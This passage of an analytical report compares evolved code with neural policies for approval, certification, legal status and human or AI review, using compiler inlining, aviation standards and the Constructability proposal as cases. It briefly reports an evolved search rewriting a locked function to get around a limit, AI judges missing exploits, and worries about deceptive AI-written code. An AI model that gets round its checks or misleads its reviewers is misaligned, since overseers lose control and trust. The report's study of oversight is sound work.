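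Other systems have similar limits. Borg filters out unsuitable machines before ranking the rest. A compiler checks that an optimisation is legal before using a policy to decide whether to apply it, so a bad policy may produce slow code but can't make the compiler apply an illegal change.

A limit works only if the policy can't get around it. One of the cache-eviction searches got around a limit by rewriting a locked function, so engineers who deploy evolved code need to keep the limit in separate software that the program can't change.

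Limits also do little to prevent choices that are allowed but bad. The bin-packing heuristic c14 never puts an item where it doesn't fit, yet it can use five times as many bins as necessary. The rolling controller stalled even though it never requested a forbidden reduction.

Engineers could force progress by blocking any reduction under 1 mm while at least 1 mm remains. This limit would have got the stalled controller moving again, and it would do the same for a neural policy. But a controller that removed only 1 mm per pass would need 98 passes to get from 100 mm to 2 mm, and the simulator stops after 25. The job could also stall again near the end. A controller with 3.4 mm left could remove 3 mm and leave 0.4 mm. The mask would then forbid a larger pass and the simulator would ignore a smaller one, so the job would stall unless 0.4 mm counts as close enough to the target. To rule that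 out, the limit would have to include a plan for the last few passes.

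## What does it take to approve each kind of policy and maintain it?

The closest comparison between the two kinds of policy comes from Google's compiler. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) evolved a rule for a decision that the compiler was already making with a neural network. The compiler checks that a change is legal before it runs either policy, so engineers can focus on how well each policy performs and how much work it takes to maintain.

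### Two policies for one compiler decision

The decision concerns inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of that function's code. If a function multiplies two numbers and a program calls it with 6 and 7, the compiler can paste in the multiplication and then reduce it to 42. But copies take up space, so a function of 100 instructions with 20 callers can become 2,000 instructions. If a function has only one caller, the copy replaces the original and the call disappears, so the program usually shrinks.

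LLVM, the open-source compiler framework that Google uses, has a hand-written inlining policy of 2,115 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Google also has a neural policy for making programs smaller. Magellan, which combines AlphaEvolve with software that tunes constants, searched for an inlining policy, starting from a rule that never inlined anything. It built each candidate into the compiler, compiled a large internal search application and measured the size of the result.

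The evolved rule is 143 lines long. On four monthly snapshots of the application, it produced programs 5.75% to 5.95% smaller than the hand-written policy did, a slightly larger reduction than the neural policy achieved. Across more than ten production programs, the evolved rule reduced size by an average of 8.79%, and the neural policy by 8.52%.

These results don't show that code is the better form for an inlining policy. Google had trained the network about two years earlier, and the evolved rule could call LLVM functions to examine any part of the program. When Chen and colleagues limited the search to the 38 measurements designed for the neural policy, the reduction on the search benchmark was 4.27% instead of 5.23%, so some of the rule's success comes from having more information. They write that it is unclear which properties, if any, make program search competitive with neural approaches.

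The line counts also need care, because the hand-written policy has to serve programs that engineers optimise for speed as well as size, while the 143-line rule deals only with size. Chen and colleagues evolved a second rule for speed, which made the test program 0.61% faster than the hand-written policy did. They warn against equating compactness with maintainability, because a rule that balanced size and speed might not stay short.

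### Changing one number

Chen and colleagues say that engineers can ship and maintain evolved rules just like compiler code written by people. The printed rule for size makes this look plausible. It inlines very short functions and some others, such as those with a single caller and at most 150 instructions. For each remaining function, it counts the instructions, giving extra weight to calls, branches and memory operations, and inlines the function if the total is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 25. Each argument of the expected type adds 7, and a constant argument adds another 10.

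For a function with a weighted total of 40 and two arguments, the threshold is 25 + 7 + 7 = 39, so the compiler doesn't inline the call. If one of the arguments is a constant, the threshold rises to 49 and the compiler inlines the call. An engineer can use this arithmetic to explain fully why the compiler treated the two calls differently. With the neural policy, the engineer could change one input at a time until the decision flipped, but that would explain only those two calls, not the next one.

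Changing the rule is riskier than reading it. If a programmer has marked a function for small size, the rule subtracts 20 from the threshold. An engineer who wanted even less inlining of such functions might raise the 20 to 30. The threshold would then be −5, and the code seems to prepare for this by taking the larger of zero and the result. But the variable is an unsigned 32-bit number, which can't be negative. Subtracting past zero wraps around to the top of its range:

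$$25 - 30 \;\rightarrow\; 2^{32} - 5 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}291$$

This is larger than zero, so the code keeps it. If a size-marked function took no arguments, the compiler would then copy it into all its callers, however long it was, which would greatly increase inlining when the engineer had asked for less.

The printed constants only just avoid this. A function with complicated branching loses another 5 points, so the lowest possible threshold for these functions is 25 − 20 − 5 = 0. Raising either penalty by 1 would take it below zero. Repairing the faulty guard would not have improved the rule's score during the search, because the evaluator used only constants that never triggered it.

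An experienced C++ programmer might notice the problem, and the fix takes one line. Rerunning the evaluator would probably also reveal it, if the test application contained such functions. So although the edit takes a minute, approving it requires the same benchmark run as approving a retrained network.

The rule for speed can mislead readers in a different way. Engineers can change its constants without rebuilding the compiler. The code gives each constant a default value, but a comment at the top lists other values, evidently the tuned ones.

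| Setting | Default in the code | Value in the comment | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | 60 | 200 | 10 to 200 |
| Multiplier for frequently run calls | 3 | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Bonus for each constant argument | 40 | 68 | 0 to 100 |
| Bonus for each level of loop nesting | 40 | 12 | 0 to 100 |
| Penalty if a function calls itself | 50 | 22 | 0 to 100 |

Anyone approving this rule has to approve its settings along with its code, because an engineer who used the default settings would be running a different policy. It is easy to describe the wrong version. Chen and colleagues write that the rule applies large bonuses for loops. This fits the defaults, where a loop adds 40 to a threshold of 60, but not the listed values, where it adds 12 to a threshold of 200.

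Two of the listed values are at the top of their allowed range, so better ones may lie outside it. The last setting, a penalty for recursive functions that the tuner set to 22, has no effect because code outside the evolved part handles those functions before the evolved rule runs. A reader has to know the surrounding code to see this, as with the useless scores in the bin-packing heuristic c12.

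### Regressions, drift and replacement

When a compiler update makes an application larger, engineers have to find the inlining decisions responsible. Each inlined call changes the size of the function around it, which can change later inlining decisions, and later stages of the compiler may shrink the result. With either kind of policy, engineers would probably have to switch decisions off in groups and rebuild. Once they had found the bad decision, they could read the evolved rule to see why the compiler made it, and change that part of the rule. With a network, they could add an exception that is checked before the network runs, or retrain the network and check whether other decisions had changed.

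Policies can also get worse even if nobody edits them, because the programs they are used on change. Chen and colleagues conclude from the four monthly snapshots that evolved rules last without continual retraining. But the neural policy was about two years old and still came within 0.27 percentage points of the evolved rule on the production programs. That is better evidence that a network can last than the snapshots provide for evolved rules. Nobody has tested a two-year-old evolved rule, so we don't know whether the two last equally well.

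Code makes it easier to review what a policy assumes. For example, an engineer can question whether 150 instructions is still a sensible limit for functions with a single caller, and test that number separately. But engineers have to rely on measurements of program size for the first warning of a problem, and those measurements work the same way for a neural policy.

When performance falls, engineers can retune the constants or run a new search. Retuning keeps the structure of the rule, so people who know it don't have to start again. But retuning needs plenty of data, as Sim and colleagues' attempt to retune c12 on five instances showed. A new search may return a rule with a different structure. Magellan's two rules both compare a function's cost with a threshold and favour constant arguments, but the rule for size depends heavily on special treatment for single-caller and read-only functions,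 while the rule for speed depends on loops and vector instructions. Some of this difference is expected because the rules have different goals, but an engineer who had spent months with the first rule would still have to learn most of the second.

There may also be nobody who can explain an evolved rule. The person who wrote a line of a conventional compiler can often explain it, or has left an explanation in a discussion with reviewers. The evolved rule for size has comments, several of which begin with "Crazy Idea", but they describe only the intended benefit, not how the search arrived at numbers like 7 and 10.

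Starting each new search from the current rule could reduce this loss, and it may also improve performance. In the speed experiment, Gemini 3 Pro started from a rule that never inlined and had not beaten the hand-written policy after 100 rounds, which took about a week. It then started from the best rule found by the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about 2.4% slower than the hand-written policy, and reached the 0.61% gain. A search that starts from an existing rule can still rewrite all of it, but engineers can compare the old and new versions line by line. They would learn very little from comparing two sets of network weights.

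If engineers accept a slightly worse result, the search can sometimes give them a rule that needs almost no maintenance. Chen and colleagues also evolved a priority rule for register allocation, which decides which values a processor keeps in its fastest storage. The resulting rule gives every value the same priority, so the compiler handles them in the order they arrive. On a large workload, this came within 0.15% of the elaborate hand-written rule.

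There is little record of how maintenance has gone in practice, so the discussion above describes how it would probably go. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had provided insights for compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%, which is close to Magellan's average. Neither account says that Google has replaced its neural inliner with the evolved rule, or how many hours its engineers have spent on either.

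### What aviation rules ask of source code

A compiler team can approve a rule on its own judgement, but developers of onboard aircraft software have to satisfy a regulator. The main standard, DO-178C (2011), sets out what they must show at each of several levels, up to Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

Developers write code to meet requirements and derive tests from those requirements, not from the code. *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*, by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, describes the result as a complete trace from requirements through to code and test cases. With evolved code, the code comes first. The evolved inlining rule shows the difficulty, although an inliner is not flight software. The search's only goal was a smaller program, and the whole rule serves that goal, so no requirement explains why a constant argument should add 10 to the threshold.

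Engineers could afterwards write the missing requirement that "the threshold shall rise by 10 for each constant argument". A test would confirm that the code meets it, but because they had copied the requirement from the code, the test could show only that the code does what it does. DO-178C allows derived requirements, which don't follow from higher-level ones. Developers have to give a reason for each and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, but for a number in evolved code the true reason would often be that it scored well.

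Some evolved programs would be much easier to approve, especially after experts have worked on them. Herrmann and Pallez's simplified bin-packing rule avoids awkward gaps whenever possible, and each of its two numbers has a stated purpose. Its three-sentence description could serve as the requirement, and a programmer could write new code from it. The approved program would then be conventional software based on an idea from the search. The heuristic c14, whose scores depend on the order of the bins, has no such description.

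#### Coverage and dead code

Developers also measure structural coverage, or how much of the code their tests run. A report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, written under the older DO-178B, says the purpose is to measure how complete the tests are and to help show that the software does nothing unintended. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) calls the Level A requirements extremely rigorous.

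The inliner's test for "one caller and at most 150 instructions" shows how the demands increase. At Level C, tests have to run every statement. At Level B, they also have to make every decision come out both ways. At Level A, they have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here:

| Callers | Instructions | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Yes |
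| 2 | 100 | No |
| 1 | 200 | No |

If tests based on the requirements don't run some of the code, developers have to find out why. NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible reasons, and Rapita Systems, another maker of testing tools, explains what to do about each.

| Why the code did not run | What developers do |
|---|---|
| It does something necessary that no requirement mentions | Add the requirement and tests for it |
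| A requirement covers it, but no test does | Add the test |
| No requirement covers it and the software doesn't need it (dead code) | Remove it |
| It runs only in certain configurations (deactivated code) | Show a configuration in which it runs |

This procedure would suit evolved code quite well. It would expose the penalty for functions that call themselves, since no test could make that line run. It would also have exposed the fault that can leave the evolved Car Racing program stuck off the track, because someone would have had to test the rarely used line that contains it.

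The time needed to approve an evolved program depends on how much unused code the search left in it. Reviewers must explain each line that has not run, and there is no programmer to ask whether the line is left over from an earlier version or guards against a rare case. For a program of several hundred lines with many special cases, this could easily take longer than the search did.

Coverage is much less informative about programs that are mostly formulas. Every line of c14 runs each time an item arrives, so a single test can cover all of it without revealing how badly it does on other items. A neural network is an extreme case because the code that runs it consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and nearly any input runs every loop. Full coverage wouldn't show whether the weights produce sensible decisions.

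### The separate rules for learned components

Because of this mismatch, regulators and industry have been writing separate rules for machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the technology as producing complex functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". That also describes how evolved programs are produced, although they are ordinary code.

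The main industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is not finished. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been working on it since 2019. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, including any gaps in the standard, is due in June 2027. Neural policies of the kind compared here are usually trained with reinforcement learning, so their developers will have to wait longer for guidance than, say, developers of image classifiers.

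The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is at a similar stage. It published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March and the agency had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. A concept paper sets out the agency's thinking and isn't binding.

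For now, developers of an evolved program can therefore at least attempt approval under a standard that certifiers already know, whereas developers of a reinforcement-learning policy have no finished standard written for it. The size of this practical advantage depends on whether certifiers would treat evolved code as ordinary software.

In a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that AI tools may not need formal approval if people fully and independently verify their output, while a tool whose output goes unverified should have to qualify. The paper does not mention evolved code, but the same principle would apply. Developers would not have to certify the language model that proposes programs, provided they could verify the finished program by other means. But if the evaluator's score is the main evidence that a program works, they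 would have to show that the evaluator can be trusted.

Neural policies don't allow this separation. EASA writes that a machine-learning system's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. It asks developers how they chose and labelled the data, whether the data represent real conditions, and how they will detect drift after deployment. c14's results on unfamiliar data show that these questions are also worth asking about evolved programs.

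In its framework, EASA asks developers to declare the conditions in which a system is meant to work. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of the draft concept paper, describes this declaration as a stand-in for tracing behaviour to requirements. According to the summary, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs in which people have written every rule and can trace it. An evolved program fits neither category, because it doesn't reason from a store of knowledge while it runs, as symbolic AI does, and people haven't written its rules.

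### Whether EU law counts an evolved program as AI

The same question arises under the EU's AI Act, which applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. The definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". That exclusion fits a conventional program but not an evolved one, because a search produced the evolved program's rules.

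A program that falls outside the exclusion must still infer something to count as AI. The Borg function doesn't appear to, since it computes the same formula for every machine. But the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret inference broadly. They include inference that happens while developers build a system, and they accept that an element of the definition may be present in that phase and absent later. They also refer to the ability to derive "models or algorithms" from data, and list search and optimisation methods among the techniques that count.

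On this reading, the Borg function would probably satisfy the inference part of the definition, because a search derived it from records of past workloads. Training software computes a neural network's weights, and once they are fixed, the network only does arithmetic. It is hard to see how the law could cover such a network but exclude the function on the ground that the inference took place in AlphaEvolve.

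If a Google engineer had thought of the same formula unaided, it would be a rule defined solely by a natural person, so two identical functions could have a different legal status because of where they came from. An evolved program is harder to classify if an engineer has simplified it, or retyped it after checking every line. The guidelines do not mention evolved code or say how much human work would make a rule a person's own. Data Protection Report's legal commentary, *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), found that the draft guidelines repeated and magnified the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules.

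Other exclusions might cover the Borg function anyway. The Commission excludes some systems that only make established optimisation methods faster or more efficient, such as machine learning that helps allocate a satellite's bandwidth and power. Assigning jobs to machines is a similar task. That exclusion could apply equally to a neural scheduler, because it depends on what the system does and how it compares with established methods, not on whether anyone can read the policy.

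The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. For most of the policies discussed so far, the answer would make no practical difference, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It would matter for a policy in one of the Act's high-risk areas, such as ranking job applicants, and it could matter in aviation, because EASA wrote its proposed rules in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If evolved code counts as AI there, its developers may have to satisfy the new rules in addition to DO-178C, and the program's readability would not exempt them.

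## Does the advantage last when programs are written faster than people can read them?

Readable code helps little if auditors don't have time to read it. A search may produce thousands of candidates, but only the deployed program needs an audit. The auditors' workload therefore depends on how many evolved programs a company runs, how long they are, and how often it replaces them.

### An estimate of the reading time

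If a company runs *N* programs of *L* lines each, replaces each one *r* times a year, and has *k* people read every new version at *v* lines an hour, the reading takes

$$H = \frac{N \times r \times L \times k}{v}$$

hours a year. The table assumes two readers and a careful 100 lines an hour. The shorter program is as long as Magellan's inlining rule for size, and the longer one matches the average for the ShinkaEvolve framework. To estimate how much time reviewers have, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, are a useful guide. They surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. Eight hours a week for 46 weeks comes to 368 hours a year.

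| Programs | Lines each | New versions | Reading hours a year | Reviewers fully occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | Yearly | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 143 | Monthly | 686 | 2 |
| 20 | 458 | Monthly | 2,198 | 6 |
| 20 | 458 | Weekly | 9,526 | 26 |

Reviewing a single short program is no burden. The Borg function was in production for more than a year, so a team could have spent days on its few lines. In the last row, 26 people would spend all their review time on evolved programs.

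The reading speed is a guess, and doubling it would halve the hours. Reviewers could also read only the lines that changed. If each weekly version changed 60 lines, the total in the last row would fall to 1,248 hours. But searches often rewrite most of a program, as they did in Assumpção and colleagues' runs.

The estimate covers reading a program but not understanding it, so it is far too low for programs like c14, which Herrmann and Pallez could describe only after experiments.

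A neural policy adds no reading time, since nobody reads its weights. If a company stops reading its evolved programs and relies on tests, it is checking them much as it would check networks. But code still has an advantage after something goes wrong, because two people could read the 458-line program responsible in about nine hours combined, even if nobody had read it before.

### What happens when reviewers fall behind

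No one has studied this problem in evolved policies, which are still too rare, but companies already have it with other AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed, and by April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI.

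| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had enough attention for a fixed number of changes and to have approved the rest with little scrutiny.

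The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this rate misses many defects and doesn't measure how easy the code is to maintain. It would be an especially poor measure for policies, because nobody may think to reverse a scheduler that wastes 1% of a fleet without causing a crash.

This pressure also changes how reviewers read. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One developer, asked to stay in full control of AI-written code, "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

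That shift suits evolved programs badly, because someone who reviewed only the design would not have noticed the missing slice in the cache-eviction policies or the faulty guard in the inlining rule. It may suit ordinary software, where the design matters most and tools can catch small mistakes.

Among respondents, 49% also said they met authors who could not explain their own changes more often than before, while 26% said less often. Evolved programs lack an author's explanation from the start.

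### How much human readers catch

Older research gives little reason to think human review caught most serious faults even before the volume of code grew. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises two studies at Microsoft. In one, most review comments were about style, small improvements and questions of intent. The other concluded that reviews do not find deep logic errors and are mainly useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

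The evidence on security is mixed. *SeRe* (2026) cites research in which only 1% of review comments on the Chromium browser project addressed security. It also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which more thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. If the same is true of evolved programs, one careful reader may be more useful than two hurried ones, and a company could halve the hours in the estimate with little loss of security.

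These studies looked at changes to large systems, where a reviewer sees only part of the code and has to infer the rest. A self-contained policy with a clear task should be easier to check, but how much easier is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured what share of the faults in evolved programs human readers find.

Monperrus concludes that AI agents should review most code instead of people, who should review only high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. Monperrus argues that human approval of AI-written code gives only the appearance of assurance, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too long. The argument draws on existing evidence, not a new experiment, and it depends on how good the AI reviewers are.

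### What AI reviewers add

AI reviewers have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Each AI reviewer received the change that had introduced a bug, without being told there was one, and ranked its findings by severity. On 1,000 bugs from open-source projects, the best model, Claude Opus 5, included the bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time. A model released five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

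An AI reviewer could have caught 64.2% of the bugs that got past the original human review and were found only later. However, the models' training data may have included some of these projects' histories. On 800 bugs from private company code, which the models could not have seen, performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the project to understand.

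Some of the AI reviewers' weaknesses would matter for evolved programs. The reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. They seldom ran the code, and some trusted misleading comments. Evolved programs can contain such comments, as in EoH.

False alarms also take up human time. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted about 1% of programs with planted bugs but rejected 14% to 16% of sound ones. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, such a reviewer flags nearly all 10, plus 13 or 14 sound ones, and a person has to tell them apart. The false alarm rate also depends on whether a program that fails only at a numeric limit counts as faulty, which people could disagree about, as the inlining rule's threshold shows.

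So far, AI reviewers don't seem to have saved people much work. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used them had no less trouble keeping up, although most said the tools made their reviews better and faster. This may be because developers with the heaviest load are the most likely to adopt them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adoption, the maintainers' total workload rose, and contributors submitted more changes.

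An AI review may not help an expert find what matters, either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to more minor problems but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save them time.

AI reviewers can make code harder to read. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, a much lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than human reviewers' suggestions did.

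### Reviewers that share the proposer's blind spots

A second reader helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each reviewer misses 20%, both miss 4% when *ρ* is 0, 12% when it is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

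Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that a model reviewing code written by a model from the same family is close to that last case, because both learned from much the same data. In three small experiments, AI models reviewed short functions, each with one planted bug, without a description of what the function should do. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. It did less well when the code violated only the conventions of a particular field.

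One such function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft needs. The rule is 30 minutes for a jet and 45 for a piston aircraft, and the bug swapped them. Claude declared the swapped values correct in all five runs. Gemini caught the error every time, so a reviewer from another company would have helped. But all four models tested missed a bug in a rule about medical diagnosis codes.

Each experiment used only five functions, and newer models may have learned these rules. Ordinary tests caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were. The results do suggest that models are likely to share blind spots about a site's own rules, such as which jobs must never share a machine, because those rules may not appear in any model's training data. Common programming mistakes are less of a problem because a model can recognise them from the code alone.

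In program evolution, the evaluator runs every candidate, which provides an outside check that these reviewers lacked. But an AI reviewer is most needed for what the evaluator doesn't check, and there it can rely only on the code and its own training. EvilGenie's AI judge missed two exploits because it didn't have the tests. Vesper's second agent is also not an independent reader if it uses the same model as the first.

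Relying on AI reviewers also undermines the argument that people can check evolved code without trusting the model that proposed it. If another opaque model does the checking, people have to trust that model instead. They can confirm a reported problem by running the program on the case in question, but they have to read the program themselves to confirm a report that found no problems.

Automated audits that don't use a language model avoid this problem. The hot-rolling audit was fast enough to keep up with any search, but it checked only the properties people had listed. A capable author can also write code that misleads its readers, so a method good at finding honest mistakes may not be enough.

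### Building whole AI systems from plain code

In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, made a much more ambitious case for readable programs in *Constructability*. They proposed that language models should write AI systems as plain code, so that developers would no longer have to train those systems as neural networks.

The plan resembles program evolution. A powerful coding model, itself a neural network, is confined to a laboratory and proposes changes to a plain-code system one at a time. People and other models review each change, and tests and simulations check the result. Only the audited code leaves the laboratory. Early versions could include small networks for narrow jobs. The goal is a collection of specialised systems rather than a single general one.

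This works only if plain code can match trained networks, which Segerie and Gédéon call the central crux. They admit that people never solved Go or large-scale image recognition without deep learning, but suggest that human programmers may just have been too slow. They cite a forecast that a lab with a strong enough model could do the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human work, and estimate that Google's entire codebase represents about 0.6 million years.

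The code also has to stay short enough to read as the program improves. Their best example is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10 its rating rose from 2748 to 3528, far beyond any human player, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, one person could read that in 140 hours. But people had studied chess for centuries and could tell the programmers what to look for, which they can't do for recognising a face.

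For harder skills, Segerie and Gédéon calculate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as in macOS. This estimate is generous because it allows no time for sleep, but reading 100 million lines once would still take a million hours, or all the review time of about 2,700 people for a year.

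They acknowledge that "the code might be huge" and that auditing it would need AI help, which brings back the problem of trusting the reviewer. They call their argument for safety weaker than their argument for feasibility. The plan needs an international agreement to keep powerful networks inside laboratories, which they consider very unstable, and it assumes that deliberate deception by the AI can be ignored. They also worry that the code could evolve towards the wrong goal.

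Critics of such plans point out that hand-written code can be hard to understand too. Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, fits in a dozen lines. A simple version makes about 25 million comparisons to sort a million shuffled items but 500 billion if the items are already in order, and a programmer can know the code well without realising this. Hand-written systems with millions of lines have far more room for such surprises.

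Some skills may also have no short program. The computer scientist Shane Legg proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Very general ability therefore can't come from a simple program, though a narrow task may still have a readable one. A model could still write a long program for a general skill, but if it contained millions of unexplained constants, it would be no easier to read than a network's weights.

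Segerie and Gédéon's own prototype shows how hard the first steps are. It combined small neural networks for petals, central disks, leaves and stems to recognise a class of flowers, mostly daisies. It was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%, while a single network of similar size scored 92%. Replacing the petal detector with another caused no noticeable loss, so the parts were fairly independent. But the parts were still networks, and the researchers had to sort the training images by hand because the language models they tried were unreliable.

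One of those parts also learned the wrong task at first, as Gédéon describes in *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, the Manifund funding page for a follow-up project. The rest of the system can adapt to a faulty part, so good overall accuracy doesn't show that a "petal detector" detects petals. A reviewer who trusted the label would be misled, as with the variable names in the Borg function.

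The planned follow-up would have rebuilt a well-known image classifier and a small language model from understandable parts, but Manifund lists it as unfunded, with no money raised. One commenter supported the project but expected it to fail, and thought that systems written entirely in plain code were impractical for the kinds of AI that cause most concern. They saw more promise in splitting one large network into several smaller ones. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Constructability* (2026) links to a recorded talk on the idea, but no larger demonstration seems to have followed.

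In a comment on their proposal, the researchers ranked possible targets by ambition, from a transparent program for filtering job applications, through a housekeeping robot that cannot learn, to a readable version of a future GPT model. Evolved programs such as the inlining rule and the rolling controllers are near the less ambitious end. Language models can now write code as fast as the plan requires. They did so at the company that He and colleagues studied, but human reviewers there could not keep up even with ordinary changes of about 60 lines.
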